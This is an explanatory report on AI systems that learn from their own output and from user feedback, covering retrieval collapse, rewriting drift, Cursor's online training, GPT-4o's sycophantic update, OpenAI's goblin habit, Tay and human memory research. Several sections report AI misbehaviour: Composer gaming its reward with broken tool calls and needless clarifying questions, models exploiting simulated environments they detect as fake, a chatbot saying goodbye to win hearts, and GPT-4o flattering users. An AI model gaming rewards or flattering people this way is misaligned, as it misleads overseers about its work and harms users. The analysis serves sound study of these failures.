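A false statement can also persist without any change to the weights. Suppose CodeBot tells a programmer to call `sort_by_relevance`, which doesn't exist, and a background process saves the note "this project sorts results with `sort_by_relevance`". The next session loads the note, so CodeBot suggests the function again and adds it to the project's guide. In a third session, CodeBot searches the project and finds both the note and the guide, which appear to confirm each other even though both come from the same guess.

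In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), of the company Graphite Growth, simulated a loop of this kind with web articles. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means finding relevant documents and putting them in the model's context before it answers. The researchers collected 1,019 questions that can reasonably be answered in more than one way, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" They gave a model real web pages and had it answer each question ten times. Then they had it expand one or more of its answers into articles, made these available as sources and repeated the process for 10 to 30 rounds.

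The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, the model's articles replaced all the sources after each round. In the second, one article replaced one source per round. In the third, the articles joined a growing pool, and a search tool chose what the model read. A question about people, products or places counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. A more general question counted as collapsed when every pair of answers that the researchers sampled were paraphrases of each other.

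Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In the largest test of the search version, the share of collapsed questions about people, products or places rose from 7 to 74 per cent. The share did not rise like this when the researchers left out articles written by the model.

After just one source was replaced with an article by the model, 23 per cent of questions of this type had collapsed, compared with 29 per cent when the model had written every source. The model cited its own articles 39 per cent of the time, other AI-written pages 9 per cent and human-written pages 7 per cent. Its own articles scored higher for directness and organisation, but even among sources with top marks for both and for relevance, it cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

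Chance partly determines what survives. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers. Even names that appeared in all ten original answers disappeared in about 7 to 10 per cent of cases. This resembles the loss of rare words in retrained models, but it can happen within a few rounds because each answer depends on about ten sources instead of trillions of words.

Druck and Smith measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were true, and left out factual questions because correct answers should agree anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a false answer would spread in the same way. The model's preference for sources it wrote itself makes this plausible, since a false article in its own style might also get more than its share of citations. However, new human writing would probably slow the loop, and the simulations added none.

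The AI-written pages that could feed such a loop already exist. A detection program classified 43 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 39 per cent in January. Druck and Smith couldn't tell how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers. They suggest filtering out AI-written pages or near-duplicates but haven't tested either remedy. A filter would also miss an article that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for ideas.

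### Rewriting the same text again and again

Stored text can also change each time a model summarises or rewrites it. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase the opening sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news stories 50 times each. Each time, the model saw only its previous version. The weights never changed, so any drift came from the repeated rewriting.

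When the models always chose the most likely next word, they soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another changed the same sentence to "The story commences with a prologue" in the first round, and "we" never reappeared. The change is trivial, but later rounds couldn't correct it because they didn't have the original for comparison.

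When the software picked words at random according to their probabilities, the sentences kept changing. In a longer test with GPT-4o-mini, chains averaged 24 to 31 distinct sentences over 50 rounds and 104 to 163 over 500. At least two thirds of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Old sentences also recurred, and alternating between two models or two sets of instructions didn't prevent this.

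This is compatible with Druck and Smith's result, because they compared ten answers from the same moment, while Geng and colleagues followed one sentence over time. A system could give everyone the same answer today and a different one next month. Geng and colleagues also counted changes of wording, many of which leave the meaning intact. They cite earlier work, including some of their own, in which repeated generation distorted information even when the model was instructed to preserve meaning.

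The simplest way to protect a memory system from accumulating errors is to keep the original conversations and write each summary from them. If CodeBot's background process instead rewrites last week's summary every night, a small error can carry over into every later version. Summaries written from the saved conversations can still contain errors, but the next night's summary doesn't have to repeat them.

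### Deleting a note and undoing an update

Once someone notices that `sort_by_relevance` doesn't exist, a developer can search for the saved note and delete it without changing CodeBot's knowledge of other functions.

If the false suggestion is in the weights instead, the developer can train CodeBot to reject the function, but this further update may interfere with similar function names. The developer can also go back to an earlier copy of the weights or remove an adapter, but this discards everything else that CodeBot learned in the same updates. Some damage in the weights is easier to repair. Dang and colleagues restored much of their model's accuracy with a few familiar facts, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights but the model fails to retrieve them. The false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked were harder to correct.

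Deleting the note also works only if the developer finds everything that came from it. The guide still recommends `sort_by_relevance`, and a summary may recommend it under a slightly different name. A careful system would record which documents each note came from, so that a correction to a document could also be applied to its notes. If the developer has already trained CodeBot on the guide, what it learned stays in its weights even after every copy is deleted.

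## What has happened in deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems comes from real people and the software they use, but it is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments because researchers can't rerun the feedback loop with one thing changed. The most direct accounts are from Cursor, which trains its models on programmers' responses several times a day.

### Teaching a model when to suggest nothing

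Tab is the part of Cursor's editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

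Cursor wanted its Tab model to make fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. A more capable model wouldn't solve this by itself, since the programmer's next step often can't be predicted from the code. In those cases, it's best to make no suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently used a separate small model in 2022 to score each suggestion and hide those that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold bad suggestions.

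In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15. At 10 per cent the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Without the penalty for rejection, a suggestion with any chance of acceptance would be worth showing. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

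The training method needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect responses to it before updating it again. That takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from interrupting programmers less often, which was the purpose of the reward.

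This is a good result for learning from use, but Jackson and colleagues don't say what else differed between the two models. Programmers also sometimes accept code that is wrong. The reward has the same weakness as the urn model of policing. If Tab became too cautious in some unusual programming language, it would make few suggestions there, so the data would contain little sign of the problem.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

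Composer, Cursor's other continually trained model, writes and edits code on request. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues write that the cycle takes five hours, which keeps almost all the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version being updated. They expect data from older versions to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update also needs a large batch of data because the signal is noisy.

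In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Faster replies may explain part of the drop in dissatisfaction. The rise in lasting edits is better evidence that the code improved, because programmers had some time to find and remove mistakes.

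The same process also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. On a task where Composer usually failed, valid attempts earned negative rewards, while invalid calls had no effect on training. Training made the valid attempts less likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, something else had to become more likely. That could include invalid calls, since nothing in the training discouraged them.

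Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but reinforcement alone could have produced them. They don't say how Cursor noticed the problem. Cursor fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

The second problem came from a reward that depended partly on the edits Composer made. When Composer asked a clarifying question, it made no edit and there was no code to penalise, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than a risky edit. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the problem by monitoring the rate, then changed the reward until the rate was stable.

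The rule resembles the one that worked well for Tab, where doing nothing scores zero. A programmer loses little when Tab shows no suggestion, but one who asks Composer for an edit and gets an unnecessary question has to answer it and wait again. The reward did not account for this extra work and delay. Every version had to pass Cursor's tests before release, so the tests presumably missed both problems in their early stages.

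### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product, because a model can exploit a flaw in any part of the software that collects and scores responses. They also argue that it is harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulated task produces a higher score, but real programmers are trying to get something done and object when the model cheats, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

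Cursor's experience with simulations gives some support for this. Federico Cassano, a researcher at the company, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that raise its score there. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in the artificial tasks it used to train a later model, Composer 2.5. In some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Training on real projects removes any shortcuts that such artificial tasks contain.

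Composer's own two hacks fit the argument less well. Programmers may have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the objections never reached the training data. The clarifying questions gave programmers no code to reject. Engineers had to correct the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues are right that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, but both hacks occurred because the reward didn't capture this.

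Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a harder test because its reward looked unusually good beforehand. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's predictions and the rate at which real users left hearts. Hearts also seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. New users who left hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

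But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. When it trained the chatbot to do so, the number of hearts rose by 28 per cent, and the chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. This problem didn't show up in Meta's measurements of users' reactions. Han and colleagues found it by reading the replies, and they suspect that this kind of hack sacrifices long-term engagement for short-term approval.

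The reliability of user feedback depends a lot on whether users can see how things turned out. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and by then they can often run the code. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may never learn whether it was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports simulations in which customers couldn't see whether an agent had completed their task, and 80 per cent of the examples the agent learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for products like its own and for mistakes that show up quickly, and weaker for problems such as a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

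Cursor expects that as agents work for hours without supervision, users will give feedback less often but will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The company is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version trained only on feedback from a bank's programmers could safely learn to put the bank's legal notice on every file, provided nobody else used it.

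### Learning from hostile users in batches

Other companies have trained on users' responses less often and with more checking. In August 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, partly to study how it could improve from its conversations. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) calls this "continual learning", but says the model is trained in large batches and never while people are using it.

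*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30 per cent of users of Meta's chatbot sent toxic messages or tried to provoke it. Users could mark a reply as good or bad and give a reason. To check how reliable these marks were, the researchers had paid raters judge samples of the replies, with three raters for each reply.

| User's reaction to a reply | Replies that the raters judged good |
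|---|---|
| Liked it | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Marked it "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Marked it "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Marked it "off topic" | 38.4% |

The marks were informative, but the raters approved of about half the replies that users had called nonsensical. They also judged only 66 per cent of the users' own messages to be good, compared with 83 per cent of the chatbot's, so imitating its users would probably have made BlenderBot worse.

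Xu and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the raters' judgements and the users' marks, and looked for ways to exclude noisy or malicious feedback. They then trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The share of replies that evaluators considered good rose from 85.3 to 94.4 per cent, and the new version was also safer in difficult conversations. The gain might look smaller to BlenderBot's actual users, because paid raters helped define what counted as good. Still, the model clearly improved after exposure to thousands of hostile people. This was a single round of learning with human checks, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a hundred automatic rounds.

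Search and recommendation systems have learned from users for much longer than chatbots have, and recent reports on them are mildly encouraging. *SERM* (2026) describes a model that judges how well search results match a query and learns from the stream of queries people send. After three rounds of learning, a small model trained to copy it was tested on live users. Negative feedback fell by 1.2 per cent, and the share of users who were still active after 14 days rose by 0.036 per cent. These improvements are tiny, but they mean the product was no worse than the existing one on those measures after the third round.

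*Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) reports on a system that suggests questions for opening a chatbot conversation. Users can click only on questions the system shows, so the researchers added data from questions people had typed themselves. In a live test, the number of different questions shown rose by 30.65 per cent, and the number of days people used the platform rose by 0.04 per cent. The result supports adding fresh data when a feedback loop has narrowed what a system shows. However, a new source of questions would probably have increased variety even if no loop had reduced it, so the test doesn't show how much damage the loop had done.

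### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback came from an ordinary update to a frozen model. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

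In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account, explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

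Before release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of maths, coding, chat and safety, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the expert testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

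The live test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on thumbs-up will produce more of it, and a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. There is good evidence that people do reward flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted assistants that endorsed their behaviour, even though the assistants' advice made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

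The thumbs data's contribution to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it doesn't report retraining the model without that one reward to check. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. A release containing a new user-feedback reward became much more sycophantic and passed every formal test, but this is weaker evidence about what the feedback would have done by itself.

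Users exposed the fault within days, as Cursor's argument would predict, but partly by complaining in public. The approval figures from the earlier live test had suggested that people were happy. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users found the model so flattering that it was unusable. Four months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many people protested because they had become attached to the older model's personality. A single average can't represent both groups, and a developer who trains on it may please one group while making the model worse for the other.

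The change was also easier to notice because it was sudden. People could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's. If the same shift had come in a hundred small updates over a month, the difference would not have been obvious on any single day.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A feedback loop can also run through a developer's own training data, without input from users. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern through several releases.

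OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody found this very alarming at the time, but the increase was much larger with GPT-5.4.

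Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that was instructed to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer reports that mentions under this personality were 3,881 per cent higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, roughly a fortyfold increase.

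The instructions explain some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Its researchers compared pairs of outputs the model had written for the same task, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the output with the creature higher, which nobody had intended.

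Cursor's two hacks came from omissions in the reward. In this case, a reward for a general style also favoured one accidental detail of that style, which is a fairly pure example of overfitting to a reward.

The habit then appeared without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes two ways this could happen. The first is transfer through the shared weights. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy outputs.

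The second is a feedback loop through reused outputs. Developers often reuse a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the rewarded outputs mention goblins more often, the examples will too, and the next model learns to mention goblins more readily. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. It also found an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

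The evidence for transfer is direct, because OpenAI measured both conditions during training. The evidence for the loop is weaker. The contaminated examples existed, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them to see how much less often goblins would appear. A broad internet fashion for goblins is unlikely to explain the pattern OpenAI describes, since it should have affected every personality more evenly.

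OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. The favoured phrase in Liu and Han's experiment also outlasted the sampling fault that produced it. As a temporary fix, OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, a written instruction to avoid mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

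Mentions of goblins are easy to notice in an answer about databases and easy to count by computer, but about five months passed between the first measurement and OpenAI's published explanation. A growing preference for one charting library would look much more like ordinary good advice, and nobody would think to count it unless they already suspected a problem.

### Tay, and changes with other causes

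Microsoft's Tay is probably the most famous example of a chatbot corrupted by its users, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, people on the message board 4chan were organising to flood it with racist and sexist messages, and Tay was soon posting similar ones. Microsoft began deleting the tweets and suspended the account. Its head of research apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*), but the company didn't explain what it had overlooked.

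Tay posted many of its worst tweets when users told it to "repeat after me", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. A program can repeat a sentence on demand without learning anything from it. According to another entry in the database, it isn't clear whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay learned it.

Other offensive replies were unprompted. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. That is plausible, but Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, which may have supplied some of its phrases. Tay also praised Caitlyn Jenner in one reply and insulted Jenner in another, and the same database notes that nobody had asked it to repeat either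 remark. Tay shows that hostile users can make a chatbot produce terrible things in public within a day, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of this was learning without the company's records.

A chatbot's behavior can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to training. In February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to a change meant to improve the service, which introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its words. OpenAI solved the problem by fixing the bug, without retraining the model.

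A company may also replace a model without changing its name. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version, which developers continued to request under the same name. They also warn that complaints on social media can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. A user who notices that a chatbot has changed usually can't tell whether it has learned something, received a new memory feature, developed a bug or been replaced by another model.

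### What companies notice and publish

Nearly all of these accounts come from the companies that built the systems, which had information outsiders lacked. Only OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's training data for goblins, and only Cursor could have known that it was discarding broken tool calls. But companies choose what to publish. Cursor's two posts advertise its own method, and OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o after a public backlash. Neither kind of account would include a slow change that users and engineers both missed.

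The selection can also make learning from use look more dangerous than it is, because companies rarely publish post-mortems of updates that work. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and explained what went wrong with one of them, the April update. That doesn't mean one update in five fails. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until after the April update, so earlier updates may also have made the model more sycophantic, by smaller amounts.

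A live test can also miss small changes. Meta's comparison used about a million prompts for each version of the chatbot, but hearts were so rare that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 28 per cent increase ran from about 19 to 37 per cent. For the version with a 9.7 per cent increase, the interval started below 1 per cent. A 3 per cent change would probably have been indistinguishable from noise. If each of 20 successive updates made something equally rare 3 per cent less frequent, such a test would probably miss most of the reductions, even though together they would cut its frequency by about 46 per cent.

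Companies normally compare a new version with the one it replaces, which is the right test for deciding whether to release it. Measuring drift would require keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the original version for months while everyone else receives the updates. None of the companies discussed here has published such a comparison. Without one, or a full record of updates, including the uneventful ones, nobody can calculate how often learning from use goes well.

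## Experiments on human memory and judgement

People also learn from their own output. Someone who often tells the story of a holiday may come to remember the story better than the holiday itself. Unlike engineers watching a live product, psychologists can control exactly what each person sees and compare people who went through a feedback loop with people who didn't.

### Remembering the last attempt

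Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, taught 12 people where 180 pictures of objects belonged on a screen. The participants practised until they had placed each object within 3.9 centimetres of its spot twice in a row. The next day they placed 120 of the objects from memory, without learning how close they had come. On the third day they placed all 180.

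For the 120 objects, the final placement was on average 4.9 centimetres from the correct spot, but only 3.6 centimetres from where the same person had put the object the day before. For 69 per cent of the objects, the final placement was closer to the second-day placement than to the correct spot. People seemed to be recalling their own last answer as well as the original lesson, much as a model learns from its own output when that output is added to its next training set.

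But people also placed these objects more accurately on the third day than objects they hadn't seen on the second, so recalling a location apparently both strengthened the memory and distorted it.

The distances alone don't prove that the second-day answer caused the shift. Suppose someone's memory of an object had already slipped four centimetres to the left overnight, and each attempt to place it scatters by a centimetre or two. Two attempts would then usually land closer to each other than to the correct spot, even if the first had no effect on the second. Bridge and Paller accept that the memory may have decayed before the second session. They also recorded brain activity during that session, and one late signal was stronger for objects that people placed near the same spot the next day. This suggests something during recall influenced the later placement, though a firmly held wrong memory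 might produce the same signal.

Repeated recall doesn't always add errors. In *The mitigating effect of repeated memory reactivations on forgetting*, people who had repeatedly recalled a set of images remembered more images and more correct details after 28 days than a control group, without reporting more false images or false details. Whether recall adds errors may depend on whether new information enters the memory at the same time. *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory* (St Jacques, Olm and Schacter, 2013), a study of people's memories of a museum tour, describes how a reminder can stabilise a memory but also let new information into it.

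Repetition can affect belief as well as memory. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A person who keeps repeating a guess may therefore grow more confident in it without any new evidence.

### Learning more from being right

People also seem to learn unevenly from the results of their choices. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested this by having people choose repeatedly between options that sometimes paid out. In some experiments of this kind, people see both what they won and what the other option would have paid.

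The usual model of such learning is the rule that CodeBot used to estimate how many programmers want comments. For an option with an estimated value $V$ and a new result $R$, it is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

Here, though, the step size $\alpha$ takes two values. It is $\alpha_C$ when the result confirms the choice, meaning the chosen option did better than expected or the rejected one did worse, and $\alpha_D$ when the result counts against the choice. A learner with a confirmation bias has a larger $\alpha_C$ than $\alpha_D$.

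In the table, a person repeatedly chooses an option that alternately pays 1 and 0. The even-handed learner uses a step of 0.25 for both wins and losses, while the biased learner uses 0.35 for wins and 0.15 for losses.

| Result | Even-handed estimate | Biased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Win | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Win | 0.59 | 0.75 |
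| Loss | 0.44 | 0.64 |

If wins and losses come at random and are equally likely, the biased learner's estimate averages 0.7 in the long run, and more experience doesn't correct it. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, report that this asymmetry generally appears across tasks and species, and argue that it makes learners too optimistic about having chosen well.

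The bias can still be useful. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated a choice between an option that pays 65 per cent of the time and one that pays 35 per cent. With the biased step sizes above, the learner comes to value the better option at about 0.8, and it undervalues the worse one to match. Both estimates are wrong, but they are further apart, which helps a learner whose choices are a little random. In a common model of noisy choice, the probability of picking the better option is

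$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of noise. With $\beta = 0.3$, a learner with the correct values of 0.65 and 0.35 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, while one with values of 0.8 and 0.2 picks it 88 per cent of the time. Across many simulated tasks with this much noise, the biased learner earned 5.5 per cent more than one that simply averaged all past results. Without any noise, it earned very slightly less.

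A stronger bias becomes a trap. If early luck favours the worse option, the learner keeps choosing it, learns a lot from its wins and little from its losses, and stays convinced. Lefebvre and colleagues worked out when this false belief can sustain itself. For a learner who always picks the option that looks better, it happens when

$$\frac{\alpha_C}{\alpha_D} > \sqrt{\frac{p_+\,(1-p_-)}{p_-\,(1-p_+)}}$$

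where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two options' chances of paying out. With chances of 65 and 35 per cent, the limit is about 1.9. If the learner picks the worse-looking option one time in ten, the limit rises to 2.2. When two options are nearly equal, even a slight bias is enough, though the mistake then costs less. The urn model of policing can also lock in an early accident, but there the police never see the missing evidence. These learners see the results of both options and still discount half of what they see.

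It is less certain how biased real people are, because someone who repeats old choices out of habit behaves much like someone who learns too little from losses. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* found that, in one dataset from Palminteri and colleagues, the difference between the two step sizes nearly vanished once the model allowed for habit. In response, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* examined a wider set of experiments and found that allowing for habit reduced the bias but did not remove it.

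Even that correction is incomplete. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learn equally from outcomes that confirm or contradict their choices but tend to repeat themselves. Fitting the corrected model to the simulated choices still produced a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment they imitated. With a better fitting method, the false bias shrank as they added data, but in one common design it disappeared only at about 7,000 choices per person, and most experiments collect 200 to 400. Five of the ten real experiments showed more bias than habit alone would produce, as did all ten pooled together. The bias is probably real, but it is smaller than earlier estimates.

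### Stories and lines passed down a chain

People can also pass their errors on to others. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which one person read a story and later wrote it down from memory, a second person read that version and did the same, and so on. The best-known story was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale unfamiliar to the participants. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, they rearranged its events, added causes they felt were missing and left out what didn't fit their idea of a story. Later researchers found the same pattern when one person recalled a story several times and when people recalled it in pairs.

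These errors tend to skew in particular directions. In *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who has forgotten last Wednesday's breakfast and may confidently name what they usually eat. If everyone in a chain fills gaps with the same kind of guess, the errors add up instead of cancelling, like the constant push in the mathematics of retrained models.

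A short chain of retellings can be misleading. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first two people in a chain still passed on the contradictory details, perhaps because these were surprising, but later retellings favoured the stereotypes.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, in *Iterated learning* (2007), used numbers, which are easier to score than stories. Each participant learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, then predicted the second quantity for new values of the first. The next participant learned from those predictions. The researchers started different chains with different relationships, but the chains tended to end with a straight rising line, in which both quantities increase together. This happened even though all the participants were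 trying to learn the relationship in their examples as well as they could.

*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* points out that rising lines may spread either because they are easier to learn or because people guess a rising line when they remember nothing. Either explanation would produce the same chain.

Models that process each other's output also drift towards the familiar. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports this for models that pass pictures and descriptions back and forth, and compares the result with Bartlett's chains. People seem to add more of their own than models do, according to a comparison in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*.

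### Why a chain returns to its starting assumptions

Kalish and colleagues explain their result by treating each person as a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior, $p(h)$, which is the probability they give to each belief $h$ before seeing any data. After seeing data $d$, they update it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Here $p(d \mid h)$ is the chance of seeing that data if the belief is true, and $p(d)$ is the chance of seeing it averaged over all beliefs. Assume that each learner has the same prior, picks one belief at random according to the updated probabilities, and generates examples from it for the next learner.

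Now imagine a very large number of such chains, and suppose that in one generation the share of learners with each belief happens to match the prior. The data they produce then appears with exactly the probability $p(d)$ that the next learners expect. The share of those learners who adopt belief $h$ is

$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

so the prior reproduces itself. If every belief has some chance of leading to every other, a standard theorem guarantees that the chains approach this same distribution from any starting point.

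A simple case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the first learner in a chain knows for certain that a relationship falls, but everyone after them starts out 80 per cent sure that it rises and 20 per cent sure that it falls. Each learner passes on a single example, which matches their belief 90 per cent of the time.

| Learners after the first person | Chance of believing that it rises |
|---|---|
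| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 80% |

The tenth learner's belief contains almost no information about what the first person knew. Passing on more examples each time would slow the loss, but the chain would eventually reach the same result.

A chain of Bayesian learners keeps switching between beliefs, whereas a fitted model that trains only on its own samples eventually repeats a single outcome forever. However long the chain runs, about one learner in five believes that the relationship falls. The variety persists because every new learner starts with the same prior. Suppose a learner begins as if they had already seen two programs, one using each of two charting libraries. If they then see 100 programs and none uses the obscure library, they still give it a share of about 1 per cent on average, so it can come back, which it never could with a model that copies frequencies.

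The prior therefore works rather like a small supply of fresh data, except that it comes from the learners instead of the world. If the learners share a mistaken assumption, the chain will preserve that assumption and lose the evidence against it.

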